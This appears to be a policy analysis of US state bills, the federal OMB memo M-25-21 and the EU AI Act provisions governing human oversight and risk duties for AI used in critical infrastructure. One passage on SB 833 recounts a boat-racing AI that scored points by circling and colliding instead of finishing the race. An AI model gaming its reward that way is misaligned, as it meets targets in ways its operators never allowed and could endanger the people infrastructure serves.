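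The New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1124* (2026) copied Montana's list of compelling interests, including the policy for infrastructure. It would have expressly allowed the state to require such a policy, but it left out the duty to write one. A House committee backed the bill 15–0, and the House passed it on a voice vote in March 2026. The Senate voted on it in May, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026) records that it went to interim study and did not become law.

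### Human approval in state agencies: SB 833

In California, Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney proposed that people decide whether an AI system's plans went ahead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), a staff analysis of his bill, describes this as a duty on state agencies that used AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. The definition of critical infrastructure included dams, water systems, energy, transport and emergency services.

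From July 2026, someone at each agency would have had to monitor the system in real time, and review and approve any plan or action it proposed before the system carried it out. If the agency's oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive", the agency would have had to review the system's actions periodically instead. Each year, a named employee would have had to take training and assess the system. The assessment would have had to cover risks of "mass casualty events" or more than $500,000 in property damage, and a summary of it would have gone to the state's Department of Technology. Montana's Act has no comparable requirements.

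The committee's staff explained the danger with a boat-racing game. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was developing an AI system that learned it could score more points by circling a harbour and colliding with other boats than by winning the race. An AI system that runs a grid and is rewarded for the wrong thing might likewise meet its target in a way its owner would never have allowed, and a person watching might notice. Oakland Privacy, a privacy group that supported the bill, wrote that "trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure".

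An earlier, broader version required any entity whose conduct could materially affect critical infrastructure to report serious AI incidents, within four hours if there was a continuing urgent threat to the public. The penalty for not reporting was at most $500 for every seven days. Industry groups led by the trade association TechNet objected that the reports would contain trade secrets and that a state database of them would be a security risk. McNerney agreed to remove the reporting rules, partly because they might conflict with other bills. The committee's staff thought this had dealt with the industry's main concern.

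The bill's remaining provisions bound only state agencies, not private power companies. The staff analysis notes that CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, was about to become the first operator in North America to manage outages with AI. But CAISO is a non-profit corporation, so it is unclear whether the bill would have covered even this use of AI.

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) reports that the Department of Technology expected the bill to cost it $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year afterwards. The Office of Emergency Services expected to spend $4.6 million and then $2.6 million a year, for six staff and some monitoring software. The state's fire service, CAL FIRE, already had people overseeing its AI tools but could not work out what this cost. The committee thought the total across all agencies might reach tens of millions of dollars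 a year, depending on how many used such systems.

That number was hard to obtain. The Department of Technology had surveyed 204 state bodies about high-risk automated decision systems, and all 198 that replied reported having none. The privacy committee's staff found this hard to reconcile with the state's growing use of AI. The survey's definition may partly explain the result. It covered decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as those on housing, credit and health care, so an agency that used AI to set traffic signals could truthfully have reported no high-risk system. Because the definition was written to address unfair decisions about individuals, the resulting inventory was little use for finding physical dangers.

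The California Senate passed SB 833 37–0 in June 2025, and the Assembly's privacy committee approved it 15–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney said it would be the first such law in the nation. The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which weighs bills against the state budget. The committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025), dated 29 August, lists it as a "two-year bill", meaning it was postponed to the second year of the session. The committee held it back on 13 August 2026, according to GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 833*. *Legislative Update*, from CSAC, an association of California counties, called bills that failed at those hearings "effectively dead".

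### A regulator that can refuse: SB 1011

*California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes McNerney's next bill, SB 1011. McNerney introduced it in February 2026, this time aiming at electricity and gas utilities, including private ones.

According to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026), the first version of the bill would have barred utilities from using a high-risk automated system unless a person approved its output and a licensed engineer approved anything that amounted to an engineering decision. It would have banned systems that acted independently. Each system would have had to spend 18 months in a trial mode, with staff checking and approving every change. Utilities would also have had to give unions 180 days' notice of systems that would materially affect their members' work.

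The committee's staff noticed that "automated decision system" covered a lot of old equipment that has no AI. An automatic recloser cuts the power when it detects a fault on a line and restores it if the fault was temporary. Some gas valves close by themselves when sensors detect an earthquake. These devices would be nearly useless if they had to wait for a person's approval, so the bill could have led to fires and injuries that they now prevent. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated systems at publicly owned utilities.

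McNerney rewrote the bill. The version of 18 May 2026 gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's private utilities, until January 2028 to set standards for their use of AI models. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026), the standards had to require utilities to disclose which models they used and for what, and to include rules for human review, especially where AI was high-risk or safety-sensitive. Each company would file a plan showing that it complied, and the commission could demand records to check. Publicly owned utilities would adopt consistent policies of their own.

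The commission could also prohibit a model if it found that deploying it would make the service less safe, affordable or reliable. GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026), which reproduces the text, notes that breaking a commission order is already a crime. The duty is much fuller than Montana's because an outside authority reads the plan and there are real consequences for ignoring it. It would also have largely answered Kaminski's objection to risk regulation, because the commission could have barred a utility from using a model at all.

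Unions sponsored the bill out of concern for both safety and jobs. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) quotes the state's labour federation as warning that small errors in a utility's maps or records can cascade into wildfires and gas leaks. The federation also feared that AI would displace experienced engineers. The two concerns overlap, since a utility that has dismissed its engineers has nobody to take over when it switches the AI off. But a staffing rule can also preserve jobs that don't improve safety. The bill protected only employees "needed for" safe, affordable and reliable service, and the commission would have had to determine who they were.

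Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, two large private utilities and several public ones. The Chamber argued that the new definition of an AI model was still broad enough to cover power-plant controls and outage software that utilities have used for decades. That worry seems fair, because the definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, and a court could interpret that very broadly. Other opponents doubted that the commission had the expertise to regulate AI. The Southern California Public Power Authority, which represents public utilities, complained that these utilities would have to write an AI policy even if they used no AI.

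The state expected the commission's work under SB 1011 to cost in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which utility customers would have paid. The estimate for SB 833 was in the tens of millions, but it included the cost of complying, because the deployers were state agencies. The SB 1011 estimate leaves out whatever the utilities themselves would have spent.

Three Senate committees approved SB 1011, by votes of 13–3, 7–2 and 5–2. The bill went to the inactive file at McNerney's request on 28 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026), and the full Senate never voted on it. California's legislators adjourned on 1 September and will take no further action on bills from the 2025–26 session, according to RCRC's *State Senate and Assembly Conclude the 2025-26 Legislative Session* (2026). Neither bill can now become law, so imposing either duty would require a new bill.

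### Approval within seconds and approval over weeks

Suppose the power company's largest generator fails at six in the evening. Demand now exceeds supply, and the company has perhaps ten seconds to cut off some customers before other generators start to disconnect themselves. The AI proposes cutting off an industrial estate. In ten seconds, a dispatcher could notice the proposal and approve it, but couldn't do much to check it against the state of the grid first.

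Under SB 1011 as introduced, the company couldn't have used the AI for this job. If a state agency had been running the grid under SB 833, its staff would have declared prior approval disruptive and switched to periodic review. They would have been right to, but this means the approval rule stops applying in the cases where an AI can do the most harm before anyone reacts. The bill didn't require anyone outside the agency to confirm that the exception applied, and it set no limit on the time between reviews. The duty to monitor in real time would have continued, but the bill didn't expressly require that the person watching be able to stop the system.

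Engineers can decide before an emergency which customers the AI may disconnect, how much load it may drop at once, and what conventional equipment does if the AI exceeds those limits. The May version of SB 1011 allowed this approach, because it required the commission to set rules on the "placement" of human review, and the floor analysis expected the commission to decide case by case. The commission could have required human approval of the limits and left individual actions to the AI. Montana's abandoned shutdown duty would have been a useful addition. An off switch doesn't help in the first ten seconds, but if the AI keeps disconnecting the wrong customers for ten minutes, the dispatcher can shut it off and follow the fallback plan.

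Human approval is much easier for a maintenance plan. Suppose the company has three weeks before the fire season, and its AI proposes 2,000 repairs to poles and transformers, in order of urgency. An engineer could take a few days to review the list without causing harm, so approval under either bill would have been practical.

The review could still have been worthless if engineers had too little time for it. An engineer who has to check 2,000 repairs in a forty-hour week has 72 seconds for each, and if the AI is usually right, she will soon stop looking closely. The April version of SB 1011 tried to prevent this with four conditions. Reviewers had to have expertise in the area. They had to have enough time, information and access to data to evaluate the output. They had to be free to reject it without being penalised. Finally, the company could not set targets or arrange the work in a way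 that made rejection impractical. To meet these conditions, the company would have had to assign more engineers or have them concentrate on the repairs where a mistake would be most dangerous. In May the senators replaced the four conditions with a general duty to keep enough staff for "meaningful" review, as determined by the commission.

The conditions would have done little to catch the AI's omissions, though. A pole that the AI wrongly rates as sound never appears on the list, so the engineer could carefully check all 2,000 repairs and still miss a pole that later starts a fire. To find such poles, the company would have to inspect a sample of the equipment the AI had passed over, which neither bill expressly required.

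## United States federal agencies: risk practices for high-impact AI

Neither of McNerney's bills became law, but federal agencies have had a similar duty since April 2025. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and operations, imposed it in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum requires agencies to apply seven safeguards to "high-impact" AI and stop using any that lacks them. Unlike Colorado's 2024 act, it covers physical safety as well as individual rights. It also obliges agencies to switch systems off, which Montana's law does not. Its main weakness is that each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact.

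The memorandum binds the government only in its own use of AI. It applies to executive departments, military departments and independent regulators, and it creates no rights for the public.

### What makes AI high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six things: people's civil rights and privacy; their access to things like jobs and credit; their access to critical government services; human health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; and strategic assets such as classified information.

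OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. The first includes emergency services, traffic control and the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure. Others cover robots and vehicles that could seriously injure people, the design or testing of public infrastructure that would be dangerous if it failed, and work with hazardous chemicals or biological agents. Most of the rest concern decisions about individuals, such as medical diagnosis, policing, immigration, fraud detection and federal employment.

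OMB presumes that a listed use is high-impact only where the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action, and it never defines that phrase. A footnote adds that AI can be part of a process in a listed category without meeting this test. An AI that opens the spillway gates of a federal dam by itself is plainly high-impact, but the answer is much less clear if the AI only forecasts how much water will arrive tomorrow and an operator decides what to do. OMB does specify that human oversight doesn't by itself take a system out of the definition.

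### The seven practices

For each high-impact use, the agency must do the following:

1. Test the system before deployment and prepare a plan to mitigate its risks. If the vendor won't share its code or data, the agency can query the system and study the outputs.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment and update it periodically. It covers the system's purpose, benefits, costs, data and potential impacts. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
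3. Monitor the system in use, looking for unforeseen circumstances and for changes in the system, its data or its setting.
4. Train operators to interpret the output and act on it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
6. Offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
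7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and take it into account.

OMB avoided the mistake in the first version of SB 1011 by not requiring a person to approve each activation of an automatic safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. The agency using the mechanism must still work out how to oversee it.

The impact assessment is better suited to AI used in a benefits office than to AI that controls a dam. The only impacts on the public that OMB names in the assessment requirement are those on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The agency running the dam would have to test its gate software and consider a fail-safe, but it could argue that its assessment need not describe a flood. OMB also wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risks, preferably officials who are accountable for the outcome the AI serves. That makes sense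 for a document-sorting tool, but at the dam it might mean that a manager responsible for delivering water and power accepts a risk on behalf of the towns downstream.

M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). OMB kept most of the practices but merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories, dropped a rule against using AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks, and made it easier for an agency to find that a listed use is not high-impact.

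The new memorandum also dropped a 2024 instruction that mattered for accidents, which required agencies to assess the possible "failure modes" of the AI and of the wider system around it, including failures that its human users might cause. OMB used AI that controls water treatment as an example, and named local residents and environmental experts among its stakeholders. The 2024 text encouraged agencies to draw on NIST's framework, but the new memorandum does not mention it, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025).

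### Ways out of the duty

An agency can avoid some or all of the practices in four ways.

An agency can find that a use of AI is not high-impact even though it falls in a category presumed to be. An "appropriate agency official" notifies the agency's chief AI officer of the finding in writing, and none of the seven practices then applies. The chief AI officer gives the finding to OMB on request, although a table at the end of the memorandum implies that agencies report such findings routinely. Under the 2024 rules, only the chief AI officer could make the finding. The finding had to be based on a documented risk assessment of the particular system, and OMB had to receive the evidence within 30 days.

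The chief AI officer can also waive one or more practices for a particular system. To do so, the officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment, that the practice would increase risks overall or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision downwards, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. Waiving a single practice is therefore harder than avoiding all seven by finding that the use isn't high-impact. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and each such finding, with its justification.

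Pilots are exempt from the risk practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still let people opt out where possible and apply the practices "where practicable". OMB sets no maximum length for a pilot.

Finally, the practices do not bind intelligence agencies, and the memorandum does not apply to AI used as a component of a national security system. When OMB consulted on the 2024 version, which had a similar exclusion, some commenters feared that agencies could exempt systems with only a trivial security purpose, according to OMB's summary (2024). The Defense Department has to follow the practices for its other systems but doesn't have to list individual uses in a public inventory, so outsiders can't easily check whether it follows them. The definition of "agency" also leaves out government-owned facilities run by contractors,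 including laboratories that do national defence research. It is unclear how much this excludes, because the memorandum also covers AI used on an agency's behalf.

An agency that doesn't comply and uses none of these exceptions must "safely discontinue" the AI. The memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using it.

### What agencies did by 3 April 2026

Agencies had 365 days to put the practices in place. Many had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, because the earlier memorandum set a December 2024 deadline. In April 2026 reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, and the results are in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

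The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most to do, filled in nine compliance fields in its public inventory for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It moved four other uses back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short of the requirements. These are the best signs that the duty changed what agencies did, though a completed field doesn't show how good the testing was. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, complained that the Veterans Affairs entries for 2025 described its protections in less detail than those for 2024.

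Other agencies' inventories showed gaps. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and the monitoring was still in development. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements. An agency that is missing a required practice must stop using the system unless it has a waiver or another exemption.

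The EPA also relabelled an AI records management system from high-impact to not high-impact. The Energy Department did the same for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which were its only deployed high-impact uses. Neither agency then had to apply the practices to the relabelled tools.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor published an update. Before the deadline, MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reported that the FBI, part of the Justice Department, had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses.

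FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The tool didn't appear to need a waiver, since the department had labelled it as not high-impact.

### Later inventories and an audit

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July 2026, with more than 50 high-impact uses. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several unexplained changes. Customs and Border Protection relabelled a mobile identity tool for travellers as "presumed high-impact but determined not" and deleted the risk management information it had published earlier. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although the tool had been operational since September 2025. It also deleted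 the tool's safeguard fields, all of which had been marked "in-progress".

Some of the other changes were easier to defend. The department explained that a visa database with facial recognition was only an advanced search function, so its outputs weren't a principal basis for any decision. It retired a system that scored immigrants on how likely they were to abscond, and it reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the change most in need of explanation, a downgrade, is "the one that comes with the least".

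The clearest challenge to an agency's own label came from the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms. The agency had reported no high-impact uses in the April survey. In September the inspector general found a pilot that looked for fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the agency's inventory, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, with good reason, since OMB's list expressly includes detecting the fraudulent use of government services. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to find a better way of identifying high-impact uses.

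The agency's inventory omitted this pilot, so finding it took an outsider with access to the agency's staff and documents. The agency did not publish its first inventory until March 2026. GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, reports that the agency's officials couldn't determine why earlier inventories had not been published.

### Why relabelling is attractive

If the agency at the dam labels its forecasting tool high-impact, it has to test the tool, write an assessment, find an independent reviewer, train operators and monitor the tool for as long as it runs. If it decides that the tool is not a principal basis for any decision or action, an official writes to the chief AI officer. The agency that chooses the label also wants the tool's benefits and pays for the safeguards. An official who wrongly labels a tool high-impact will notice the extra work and expense within weeks, whereas the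 opposite mistake may do no harm for years. Even an honest official might come to prefer the label that requires less work in doubtful cases.

FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses in the inventories that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not, about one for every four that kept the label. Many agencies justified this by saying that the AI was not a "principal basis". Agencies issued almost no waivers, which suggests that they find it easier to determine that a use is not high-impact than to waive the required practices.

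Some of the changes may also have an innocent explanation, that the first labels were wrong. Copilot is a general office assistant, and it is hard to see why Oak Ridge called it high-impact. NASA said it had initially identified three uses as potentially high-impact but found after a thorough assessment that they did not meet the criteria. The clustering of changes around the deadline doesn't show which explanation is right, because a deadline also gives agencies a reason to review their labels properly for the first time.

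The overall figures are ambiguous too. High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, compared with roughly 16% for rights- or safety-impacting uses the year before. But *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (Smith, 2026) reports that the whole inventory grew from 2,133 uses to 3,611, so the number in the riskier group rose from about 340 to about 430. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mostly by listing research projects it had not previously reported. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been between 13% and 14%, so its new entries account for a good part of the fall.

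A written reason for each change would help outsiders tell corrections from evasions, so the missing justifications at Homeland Security matter more than the number of downgrades. OMB already requires agencies to publish these reasons. It could also restore the 2024 rule that agencies send it the evidence within 30 days, so that someone who doesn't need the tool would see each finding.

### The dispute over "a principal basis"

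In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, gave agencies detailed arguments for a narrow reading of "high-impact". OPM explained in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that it had found agencies "overly cautious" and wanted to shorten a hiring process that takes 87 days on average. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advises that several common uses, including résumé screening and candidate summaries, are generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record and decides on that basis.

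Under OPM's test, whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision depends on what actually justifies the decision. For example, an AI system might summarise 300 applications and recommend rejecting 200. If an official reads each file, checks it against the requirements and records reasons drawn from the file, the output is not a principal basis. If she approves the list after reading only the summaries, the output is a principal basis and the agency must apply all seven practices.

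This distinction is sensible but hard for outsiders to apply. An official who reads all 300 files saves little time, so pressure to hire faster also encourages officials to skim. OPM intends to cover AI-assisted steps in its oversight of agency hiring, which may catch some of the skimming. Colorado's interim draft rules presumed that a tool had influenced a decision when the decision matched its score, whereas in federal hiring the agency itself documents that the tool had little influence.

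Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that a tool can have a significant impact on an outcome without being labelled high-impact. He noted, as OPM does, that agencies can still use a tool with that label but have to apply safeguards.

### A rare failure in a tool that only assists

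The test works even less well for accidents. On most days, the dam's operator compares the AI's forecast with the river gauges and then decides how far to open the gates. By OPM's reasoning, her own judgement justifies the decision, and the forecast is not a principal basis. Then an extreme storm knocks out two gauges, and she has an hour to act on a flood larger than any she has seen. She follows the forecast because she has little else. The forecast has become a principal basis for the decision just when an error could drown people, but the agency classified the AI by how the dam works on an ordinary day.

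A tool that filters alarms is even harder to classify. If it wrongly suppresses a warning that the dam is seeping, operators make no decision based on its output because they don't know there is one to make. OMB recognises this kind of failure elsewhere in M-25-21, where it says the risks of AI include cases where the system "merely informs" a decision or "silently declines to take an action". But that passage only explains what risk means and doesn't extend the seven practices to such tools.

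The 2024 wording was slightly better suited to rare events because it covered decisions with "the potential to significantly impact the safety of" human life, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. An unlikely disaster is easier to describe as a potential effect than as an actual one. The 2025 definition omits "potential", but its introduction refers to AI that "could have significant impacts", so a careful agency could still count a rare failure. Neither version would have covered the forecasting tool on an ordinary day, because both applied only to AI that was a principal basis for the decision.

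Agencies can interpret the test broadly. The Coast Guard classed a tool for detecting people in distress in the water as high-impact, and there too the worst failure is one that nobody notices. OMB wrote "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. The dam agency could reasonably conclude that the forecast is one of them.

Friedler thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Applying her test to every use of AI would cover many office tools and overload agencies with assessments. OMB could apply it only to the listed categories where a failure could kill many people, such as the safety functions of infrastructure and work with biological agents. The dam's forecasting tool and alarm filter would then need testing and a fail-safe, but Copilot at Oak Ridge would not need them for ordinary office work.

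## European Union and South Korea: duties on users of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act largely settles which systems need safeguards by listing high-risk uses, whereas OMB left that decision to each federal agency. The duties attached to those uses bind private companies as well as public bodies, and include a duty to stop using a system that looks dangerous. But none of these duties applies before December 2027, and the Act exempts operators of critical infrastructure from the only impact assessment it requires of deployers.

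### How a use becomes high-risk

The Act specifies in advance which systems are high-risk, so a deployer can find out whether it has duties without estimating the probability or severity of harm, the two parts of the Act's definition of risk. Some systems are high-risk because they belong to products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Most of the systems that concern deployers are high-risk because their intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and health insurance, policing, migration, and the courts and elections.

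A provider can take its system out of the high-risk category by documenting why it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must do this before selling the system. It must also register the system and, if national authorities ask, show them its reasoning. In the US, an agency can make a similar finding about its own system, but in the EU the provider makes it. The provider has much the same reason as the agency to avoid the high-risk label, and some customers will prefer a product that brings them no duties.

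For infrastructure, Annex III covers only AI intended as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to *Recital 55*, on Mishcon de Reya's website, legislators included these systems because a failure could endanger people's lives and health "at large scale". This is the closest the rules for deployers come to mentioning catastrophe. Dams that supply drinking water or power fall within the listed areas, but chemical plants and dams that only hold back floods don't seem to.

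The chlorine-dosing software is hard to classify. The recital describes a safety component as something that protects people or the infrastructure but that the infrastructure can run without. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a fire alarm system in a data centre, which fits this description. Because the works can't treat water without the dosing software, the software does not fit it well. On that reading, the Act would cover an alarm that warns of a chlorine overdose but not the software that could cause the overdose.

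The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, makes this reading harder to defend. Under it, AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as efficiency, automation or convenience is not a safety component, but any AI whose failure "would endanger health and safety" is one. A recital cannot override an article in EU law, so the dosing software probably qualifies even if its vendor sells it as a way to save chemicals. The company still can't be certain, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a separate passage on water supply, and a law firm's commentary on them, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, describes the route to high-risk status for infrastructure as "a narrow gateway".

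### How the Act divides the work

The provider of a high-risk system is responsible for most of the risk management cycle. Under Article 9, it must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and keep the analysis up to date throughout the system's life.

According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The article requires that any remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who decides or what level of risk is acceptable. Lawyers disagree about whether a provider may consider the cost of a further safeguard.

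In practice, the provider usually decides how much risk is acceptable. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently need an outside body to assess them, and providers of the others assess their own. A software vendor that has never visited a water treatment works may therefore decide how much risk is acceptable for the town the works supplies.

The deployer's duties are in Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must:

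- take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose;
- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and pass relevant information to the provider;
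- suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months;
- tell workers before it subjects them to the system, and tell people when the system makes or assists in decisions about them.

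The EU requires deployers to take particular actions rather than write a risk management policy, which was the main duty in Colorado's 2024 act and is the only one in Montana. A company therefore can't comply by producing a document that nobody reads. The duty to suspend is especially valuable because it applies before anyone is hurt. National authorities can enforce Article 26 with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, although each member state decides how far to fine public bodies.

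But the deployer's duties depend heavily on the provider's instructions. If the instructions call for monthly sensor checks, a company that checks monthly has followed them, even if the sensors at its old plant drift within a week. The Act partly guards against this by requiring the company to suspend the system if following the instructions may be dangerous, so having followed them is no excuse once the company has seen the drift. However, the company has no general duty under the Act to look for ways in which its site differs from the one the provider had in mind.

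### The impact assessment that leaves out infrastructure

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment contains. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often. It identifies the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It explains how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if those harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when the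 facts change.

Article 27 ordinarily covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, but its first sentence excludes high-risk systems "intended to be used in the area listed in point 2 of Annex III", which is critical infrastructure. Unlike a benefits office that uses AI to check claims, a water company that uses such a system therefore doesn't have to work out whom it could harm and what it would do about it, although its mistakes could kill people.

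The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the right to life, so an assessment for the treatment works could properly have covered poisoning. The exception may have seemed natural to legislators who associated fundamental rights with unfair decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, because a cut-off valve doesn't make decisions of that kind.

A better defence of the exception is that other EU laws already make infrastructure operators assess their risks. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires this of operators that governments have identified as critical, and the NIS2 Directive requires many of them to manage cybersecurity risks. A third document could repeat much of this work. But an operator could soundly assess floods and sabotage under those directives without asking how its new AI system might fail. A small water company may not be subject to either directive.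 The legislators could have let companies reuse existing assessments and required them to fill in what was missing, as they did for data protection. Under the 2026 amendment, deployers can incorporate parts of a data protection assessment into the one required by Article 27, but the infrastructure exception is unchanged.

A member state might be able to fill the gap. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public-sector deployers, and that national authorities may apply stricter scrutiny before deployment. It treats the duties on providers as fully harmonised, which would leave states little room to add to them.

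### One death is enough

The Act's reporting rules apply to much smaller accidents than the word "catastrophe" suggests. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following, according to the European Commission:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
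- an infringement of EU legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death or serious injury triggers the duty to report. The frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois set the threshold for catastrophic risk much higher, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The lower threshold suits a reporting duty, because a regulator that wants to learn from accidents needs to hear about the small ones.

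The infrastructure part of the definition covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible. If an AI system cut off a city's water for three days and the company then restored it, the outage might not qualify, though it would qualify under the first part of the definition if someone died.

Reporting of near misses is a larger gap. In its draft guidance on serious incidents, the European Commission (2025) noted that the Act does not define a plain "incident" or require anyone to report one. If an operator catches a dangerous overdose minutes before the water leaves the works, there may be no serious incident to report. Near misses are often the only evidence of how a rare disaster might begin. The deployer's separate duty to report a system that presents a risk will cover some near misses, but only where the risk came from using the system as instructed.

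A deployer must tell the provider about a serious incident "immediately", which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The provider must then notify the national authority without delay. Freshfields gives the outer limits as 15 days for most types of serious incident, 10 days after a death, and 2 days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

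Sectors with equivalent reporting rules of their own are also partly exempt. According to Taylor Wessing's account of the guidance, these include critical infrastructure, and only infringements of fundamental rights then need to be reported under the AI Act. This spares companies from reporting the same accident twice. But if the report goes to an authority responsible for water or cybersecurity and not to the one responsible for AI, nobody may notice that the same software has failed in several countries.

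### A water company's duties, step by step

Suppose a water company in the EU, serving 200,000 people, buys an AI monitor for its treatment works. The monitor reads the chlorine sensors and shuts off the dosing pump if it predicts an overdose, so it is clearly a safety component. The vendor first sold this model in 2028, after the high-risk rules had begun to apply.

The vendor acts first and has to consider at least two opposite failures. The monitor could miss an overdose, or it could raise a false alarm and shut off the chlorine, which would let untreated water through. A more sensitive monitor misses fewer overdoses but raises more false alarms, so the vendor must choose a balance and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. It then writes instructions, which might require the customer to calibrate the sensors every month and keep a trained operator on duty.

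The company assigns operators to oversee the monitor on every shift. They need the authority to override it and enough training to recognise when they should. Because the company controls the sensors, it must make sure their readings are relevant and representative, which probably means replacing the oldest ones. It keeps the logs for at least six months. It does not have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment, and no one has to approve its plans before it switches the monitor on.

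In the fourth month, an operator tests a sample by hand and finds three times the normal level of chlorine, but the monitor has raised no alarm. She stops the pump before the water reaches anyone, so nobody is hurt and this is probably not a serious incident. But the company had calibrated the sensors and followed the instructions, so it has reason to think the monitor may be dangerous when used as intended. It must suspend the monitor and inform the vendor and the authority.

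If the company had skipped the calibration, it would have broken its duty to follow the instructions. But a lawyer could argue that it had no duty to suspend the monitor, because that duty refers only to use "in accordance with the instructions". A sensible company would suspend the monitor anyway until it knew the cause.

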